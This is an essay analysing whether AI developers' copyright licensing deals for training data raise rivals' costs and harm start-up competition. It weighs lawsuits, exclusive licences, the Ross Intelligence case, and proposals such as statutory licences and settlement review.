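A legal rule that makes every AI developer pay for training data could help the largest ones if it hurts their competitors more. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025) argue in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence* that companies sometimes give in to legal demands for this reason. They settle cases they would probably win, pay for things the law may let them use for free, or even ask for regulation. Economists call the broader strategy "raising rivals' costs."

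### How a licence could burden rivals

In a patent dispute, for example, the company being sued may find an old publication that proves the patent invalid. If it wins in court, its competitors can use the invention too, but if it settles for a small sum and keeps the publication secret, they still have to buy a licence or fight the patent themselves. Lemley, who has worked on patent cases for more than 30 years, says such settlements are common, though secrecy makes them hard to count.

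Training licences could also protect large incumbents through their effect on fair use. When OpenAI pays some newspapers, other newspapers can cite the deals as proof of a licensing market, and a judge may then expect every developer to pay. Lemley and Noti-Victor add that OpenAI and a few others trained their early models without paying, while newcomers would have to pay from the start. They see a precedent in music streaming, where the established services paid a royalty that arguably duplicated another one for almost a decade before Congress made it mandatory with little controversy.

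The established developers' head start is smaller than this suggests, because models go out of date and developers copy their training data again to train new ones. If courts rejected fair use, OpenAI would have to pay for its next model as well, and probably for its old ones.

Lemley and Noti-Victor doubt that fear of lawsuits fully explains the licences. The developers who sign them are still fighting dozens of suits, and each licence covers a tiny part of the text they need and may weaken their defence. Many recent deals supply live news or private archives, which developers would have reason to buy even if training on public text were free.

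### When the strategy pays

Let L be a company's licence bill, V any value the licence has in itself (such as better data or fewer lawsuits), G the profit the company would lose if rivals entered the market, and q the chance that its payment keeps them out. Giving in and buying the licence to deter rivals is worthwhile when qG > L − V. If V is greater than L, the company would buy the licence anyway, so the deal can be explained without a wish to harm rivals.

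Whether a deal protects large incumbents also depends on the form of payment. In the invented example below, a news publisher can charge a fixed fee of $10 million a year or a royalty of 0.2 cents each time a chatbot's answer draws on its articles. The large developer's chatbot draws on them 5 billion times a year, and the entrant's 10 million times.

| | Large developer | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
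| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Annual profit before paying for news | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Fixed fee | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | $10 million (50% of revenue) |
| Royalty per use | $10 million (0.1% of revenue) | $20,000 (0.1% of revenue) |

The large developer pays the same under the fixed fee as under the royalty. The entrant would lose $5 million a year under the fixed fee, so it stays out of the market. Suppose its arrival would have forced the large developer to cut prices by 1%, at a cost of $100 million a year. If the licence itself is worth $4 million to the large developer, the other $6 million it pays buys protection from competition, and overpaying is profitable if the chance of keeping the entrant out is above 6%. Under the royalty, the entrant joins the market anyway, so the large developer gains nothing by overpaying.

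In reality, several large developers would share the benefit. If five of them split the $100 million equally, each would keep $20 million and would need a 30% chance of success to justify the same payment. Each would also prefer that one of the others paid.

A developer with pending lawsuits also risks weakening its own defence by signing a licence. If OpenAI lost the publishers' case, the ordinary minimum award for the works at issue would total $8.1 billion. A licence that raised its chance of losing by one percentage point would therefore add $81 million to its expected damages, more than the roughly $50 million a year it reportedly pays News Corp.

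### The webcasting royalty

A royalty per use is fair to small companies only if they earn about as much from each use as large ones do. In 2002, US regulators set a royalty for internet radio stations, based on what willing buyers and sellers would agree to. They relied on a deal between Yahoo and the record labels' trade association because they thought it was the only one negotiated in good faith. Mark Cuban, who had worked on the deal at Yahoo, later said it was "designed so that there would be less competition".

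Small stations could afford to pay a share of their revenue, but not a fee for every song each listener heard, so Congress suspended the rate and told the two sides to negotiate a new one. An AI start-up that gave away most of its answers could have the same problem. If the entrant in the example earned 1 cent per use, the 0.2-cent royalty would take 20% of its revenue.

Cuban's remark is rare direct evidence of motive, and no comparable statement about an AI licence seems to be public. The best-known evidence from inside an AI company is the warning at Meta against licensing even one book, which shows concern for Meta's own fair use defence. A company that wanted the law to require licences would not have had that concern. Lemley and Noti-Victor themselves accept that it is hard to attribute anticompetitive intent to the AI deals.

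Another of their examples is weaker. They suggest that YouTube created Content ID as part of its settlement with Viacom, but YouTube launched the system more than six years before the companies settled. They also think YouTube probably expected Content ID to be profitable, which would explain why YouTube built it without any wish to harm smaller video sites.

Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases and used to represent Meta. All three would benefit if judges followed his and Noti-Victor's advice to give little weight to licences in fair use cases. He also represented Google in the dispute over its scanned books and argued for the settlement, which the article now presents as a danger to competition. These disclosures are a reason to check the argument carefully, but the theory also reflects poorly on developers that buy licences.

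### Whether anyone would sue a small company

Even if licences change the law, the change hurts a start-up only if someone enforces it. Jing, who has investigated the AI industry for the Federal Trade Commission, made this objection in July 2026, arguing that copyright owners rarely sue companies that can't pay.

Her reasoning adds a limit to the settlement model used for Anthropic's case. A plaintiff can't collect more than the defendant has, so a suit is worth bringing only if p × min(D, W) > C, where p is the chance of winning, D the damages, W what the defendant can pay and C the plaintiff's costs. If a publisher has an even chance of winning $50 million and would spend $5 million on the case, suing a large developer is worth $20 million on average. Suing a start-up that has only $4 million would lose the publisher $3 million on average, because it could collect at most $4 million.

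Jing adds that a newspaper suing OpenAI can present itself as the victim of a giant, while one suing a four-person start-up risks looking like a bully. She also compares AI copyright suits with three other kinds of litigation:

- **Patents:** Companies that own patents only to license or enforce them tend to sue businesses with a lot of cash. In one study, an increase of one standard deviation in a company's cash roughly doubled its odds of facing a suit, even when the cash had nothing to do with the patent.
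- **Wages:** Lawyers who bring group claims for unpaid wages prefer national chains, because thousands of small claims add up to a large one.
- **Securities:** Lawyers for shareholders prefer companies with a high market value, because damages depend on how much value the shares lost.

Patent cases are the closest comparison. In wage and securities cases, a small defendant usually owes less, so lawyers would avoid suing it even if it could pay in full. But a start-up that pirated as many books as Anthropic did could owe just as much in statutory damages, so only its inability to pay protects it from a suit.

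The record of lawsuits mostly supports Jing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Infographic on AI Copyright Suits Worldwide by Defendants* (2025) lists one suit each against the voice generators Lovo and ElevenLabs and the language model developer Cohere, among others, but ElevenLabs and Cohere had each raised hundreds of millions of dollars. In early 2026 the blog's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI, ChatGPT, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Midjourney* (2024) added suits against Runway, Snap and Adobe, which all had plenty of money. However, lawsuit counts leave out start-ups that paid after receiving a threatening letter or gave up before anyone sued.

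### Investors and the cost of success

Jing considers the objection that a legal duty to buy licences would discourage investors even if nobody sued. She answers that informed investors would know that small companies are rarely worth suing. But investors fund a start-up hoping it will grow. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of becoming worth $2 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is $100 million. If it would owe $500 million in licence fees and damages once it succeeded, its expected value falls to $75 million, even though nobody would sue it in its early years.

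The start-up MosaicML released language models in 2023, and the software company Databricks bought it that year for $1.3 billion. Authors sued both companies in 2024, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) lists the suits as a single case. A buyer that expects such a suit will offer less for a start-up.

Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor in Suno, said that if the company had had licensing deals with record labels at the start, "I probably wouldn't have invested in it" (quoted in Jurcys and Fenwick). He thought Suno needed to build its product without constraints. His view supports Jing in one respect, because the risk of a lawsuit didn't deter him. It also supports Lemley and Noti-Victor, because a duty to license from the start might have deterred him.

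### What happened to Ross

Jing also answers the objection by arguing that any precedent will come from suits against large companies, because plaintiffs won't spend years on a case against a company that may fold. Ross Intelligence is a clear exception. Three University of Toronto students founded it, and Thomson Reuters sued it in May 2020. Seven months later it announced its closure. In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), the founders wrote that the suit had left them "unable to raise another round of funding". LawNext's *Legal Research Company ROSS to Shut Down* (2020) reports that the suit also hurt their chances of finding a buyer.

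The case continued for almost six years after the closure and led to the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. Ross had no money to run its service, but its insurance covered its legal costs. Jing assumes that most small AI companies have no such insurance. Ross also chose to keep fighting. It withdrew a motion to dismiss part of the case so that Thomson Reuters couldn't drop those claims voluntarily, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. It also countersued, accusing Thomson Reuters of using anticompetitive tactics to protect Westlaw, according to Crowell & Moring's *The San Francisco start-up accuses the media giant of anticompetitive practices*.

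Thomson Reuters had reasons to sue beyond collecting damages. Ross competed directly with Westlaw, and Montgomery-Reeves notes that Thomson Reuters had its own AI search tool trained on the same headnotes. A suit that removes a competitor can be worth bringing even if the plaintiff collects no damages, so Jing's formula needs another term for the benefit of having one fewer competitor.

A newspaper would gain much less from the failure of one small chatbot company. Jing's argument therefore works better for publishers that sell only content than for those that also sell AI products. Thomson Reuters is in the second group, which may grow as more publishers build their own search tools and chatbots.

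Ross's failure doesn't support Lemley and Noti-Victor's theory either. The company closed before large developers began signing licences with news publishers, so those deals can't have caused it to fail. The cost of litigation and years of uncertainty were enough to shut it down.

### Exclusive licences

Jing thinks exclusive licences are a more lasting danger to competition than the effect of licences on fair use. If a publisher licenses its archive exclusively to one developer, competitors can't buy access at any price. They could still copy the public material if courts accept fair use, but not material behind a paywall or in a private database.

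The law professor García describes recent deals as exclusive and warns that they create "data moats" around the largest developers. Her examples include OpenAI's agreements with Reddit and News Corp. But Reddit also licenses its posts to Google, and News Corp has since signed with Meta. Disney's licence to OpenAI for Sora was exclusive only for its first year, and Sora closed before that year ended. Most contracts are secret, so exclusive deals may be more common than public announcements suggest.

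A deal can also favour one developer without being exclusive. The economist Peukert points to volume discounts, early access and other preferential terms. A publisher might also offer the same archive to everyone for $50 million a year, a price only a few companies could pay.

Owning a platform can shut out competitors more completely than licensing its data. A developer that owns a platform can train on its users' posts without a licensing deal and deny everyone else access to them. García gives the example of xAI, which acquired the social network X in 2025.

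### Large publishers and collective bodies

Peukert expects the fixed cost of negotiating each deal to concentrate both sides of the market, with a few large publishers selling to a few large developers. CJR reports that most news publishers can afford neither a formal deal nor a lawsuit. A start-up trying to buy data has the same problem, because it can't spread lawyers' fees or the cost of indemnities over billions of dollars in sales.

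Peukert also argues that developers need a constant supply of new data, which makes lasting access more valuable than a single purchase. He cites an experiment in which personalised news recommendations stopped increasing clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what each person had read. The experiment tested data on readers' behaviour, not articles, so it is weak evidence of how quickly training text loses value. His argument is more convincing for grounding, which needs current articles.

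Collective licensing bodies, which sell permission on behalf of many copyright owners, would cut negotiating costs. Peukert mentions the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. Their AI licences mainly let companies' staff use articles with AI tools and are not designed for training a public chatbot.

Jing warns that the same bodies could make it cheap to pursue small developers. Some patent owners already send thousands of nearly identical letters to small businesses and settle for a few thousand dollars each. In the earlier example, the publisher had no reason to sue a start-up with $4 million because the case would cost $5 million. If a collective body could bring a standard claim for $100,000, the case would be worth $1.9 million on average. A start-up might gain more from one simple licence than it lost from stricter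 enforcement, but only if the fee was in proportion to its size.

### Evidence that small companies can compete

Several small developers, including Klay, Bria and ProRata, have bought licences. Bria and ProRata offer revenue sharing, which works like the percentage of revenue that small webcasters wanted, since a start-up with few sales pays little. Perplexity has licensed articles from more than 200 local newspapers owned by Gannett, but it is worth billions of dollars and is small only in comparison with OpenAI or Google.

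Many start-ups don't need to train a large model. They can adapt an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for others to use, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral do. These start-ups don't copy the original training data, so they have little reason to buy a licence for it. However, courts might hold that the parameters contain unlawful copies. If courts rejected fair use for grounding, a start-up whose product looks up the news would need permission for that use.

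Licence fees are also small compared with the largest developers' computing costs. Meta reportedly pays News Corp up to $50 million a year, and had capital spending of about $72 billion in 2025. A start-up that can't afford such a fee usually couldn't afford to build the most capable models even if copyright law didn't require a licence.

Licensing fees can exceed the cost of a cheaper model's final training run. DeepSeek put that cost at about $5.6 million for its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments, and a fee the size of News Corp's would have been nine times as much. Developers' total fees are low only because they license a small share of their data. If the law required them to license every book, the bill at HarperCollins's rate would be billions of dollars. That would seriously burden Meta, and almost no start-up could pay it.

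### What nobody has measured

No published study seems to have measured whether licensing deals reduced the number of new AI developers, their funding or the choice available to users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the data. It records who supplies, funds or owns whom among about 9,700 organisations, based on relationships that a language model extracted from over 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026.

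Researchers can use the dataset to see how concentrated these relationships are and which companies many others depend on. But Cen and colleagues began their search with 36 large model developers, so the dataset covers small ones less well. It also leaves out private deals, including most licence terms. Even a complete dataset would show only that large companies have many licences, not whether the licences made them large.

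Evidence on whether lawsuits deter investors is mixed. Ross couldn't raise money after Thomson Reuters sued it, but investors kept funding Suno while major record labels were suing it. Suno survived, however, and nobody has counted the music start-ups that investors turned down because of legal risk.

Prices would be the most useful evidence, because the theory predicts that small developers pay a larger share of their revenue for the same content. In the news deals with reported prices, the buyers were Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and no comparable figures exist for small buyers. Researchers could also compare investment in music, where licences are now common, with investment in a field where they are rare, before and after the first large deals. The results would be hard to interpret, because music generators improved quickly over the same period.

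### Reviewing settlements for harm to outsiders

Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to check whether a settlement would harm companies outside the case, particularly in copyright and patent disputes and in disputes between competitors. Judges already consider the interests of absent people in class actions, and concern about competition was one reason Judge Chin rejected Google's books settlement. Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest judges could invite comments from outsiders when they see a risk of such harm.

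Court review of settlements would miss most AI deals, because the parties usually sign licences without a lawsuit. In an ordinary federal case, the two sides can end the suit by filing a joint notice without the judge's approval, so the rules would have to change. Even then, companies could avoid review by settling before anyone filed a complaint. A judge would also struggle to predict how one licence might affect competition years later.

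Disclosure would be easier to apply to licences. Drug companies must report patent settlements to the Federal Trade Commission, which checks whether a patent owner paid a competitor to stay off the market. Lemley and Noti-Victor say this has made such payments less common. Developers could report large content deals in the same way. Confidential reports would be safer than published ones, because publishers that knew one another's prices might find it easier to raise them together.

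They also propose that judges who find training highly transformative should disregard licences, as courts did in the Google Books case. Deals between large companies would then have little effect on small ones. Copyright owners would object that a freely negotiated licence is the best available evidence of what a use is worth. A judge who tried to exclude only the strategic licences would need evidence of motive, which is usually secret.

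### Access at a regulated price

Peukert proposes a statutory licence, under which any developer could train on copyrighted web material without asking each owner, in return for a fee. A public body would set the fee and review it regularly, and collecting societies would distribute the money. Larger developers would pay more. A start-up would get the same data as OpenAI on the same terms, and small publishers would get paid without having to negotiate.

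He expects critics to say that this would reduce private bargaining, and answers that a patchwork of exclusive deals would be worse for competition. Other objections are harder to answer. Owners would lose the right to refuse, which matters to authors who don't want AI trained on their work at any price. If courts accept fair use, the scheme would also charge start-ups for what they could have had for free.

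Regulators could also set the wrong fee. They set the webcasting royalty, under a statutory licence of this kind, based on a deal that, by Cuban's account, Yahoo had designed to reduce competition. The body that sets these rates today is more sceptical of private deals, according to Lemley and Noti-Victor, but developers and publishers would still have a reason to sign deals that influenced the rate. Peukert discloses membership of VG WORT and GEMA, collecting societies of the kind that would handle the payments.

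García proposes a narrower rule for exclusive deals only. A publisher could license its archive exclusively to one developer for about six months. After that, anyone could license it at a rate set by law, deliberately a little below the normal market price. Publishers could avoid the rule by not signing exclusive deals, so most bargaining would remain private.

This rule would leave owners with more control than Peukert's scheme, but it would be easier to avoid, because a publisher could offer its archive to everyone at a price only one developer would pay. The rule also wouldn't help competitors of a company that owns its source of data, as xAI does. And if exclusive deals are as rare as they seem, it would seldom apply.

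### Voluntary schemes and antitrust law

Copyright owners can set up collective licensing schemes without new legislation. Really Simple Licensing, the standard behind the RSL Collective, lets publishers attach payment and credit terms to their websites in a form that crawlers can read. CJR reports that BuzzFeed, Vox Media and USA Today Co. have joined. A start-up could accept the same terms as Google without hiring lawyers to negotiate. But developers don't have to take part, and those that expect to win on fair use have little reason to join. Publishers that set prices jointly could also face antitrust claims like the one X brought against the music publishers.

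Jing thinks antitrust law can already deal with exclusive licences. García thinks it is too slow, and cites the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which regulators had allowed years earlier. The outcome supports her view. In November 2025, after she wrote, the judge ruled for Meta, partly because competition from TikTok had changed the market since the case began.

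An exclusive licence would be easier to challenge than an old merger, because a court could cancel the exclusivity clause without breaking up a company. The challenger would usually have to show that the licence shut competitors out of a substantial part of the market. A licence to one newspaper's archive would rarely do that, but a case would be more realistic against a developer that had tied up most of the recorded music or scientific journals its competitors needed.
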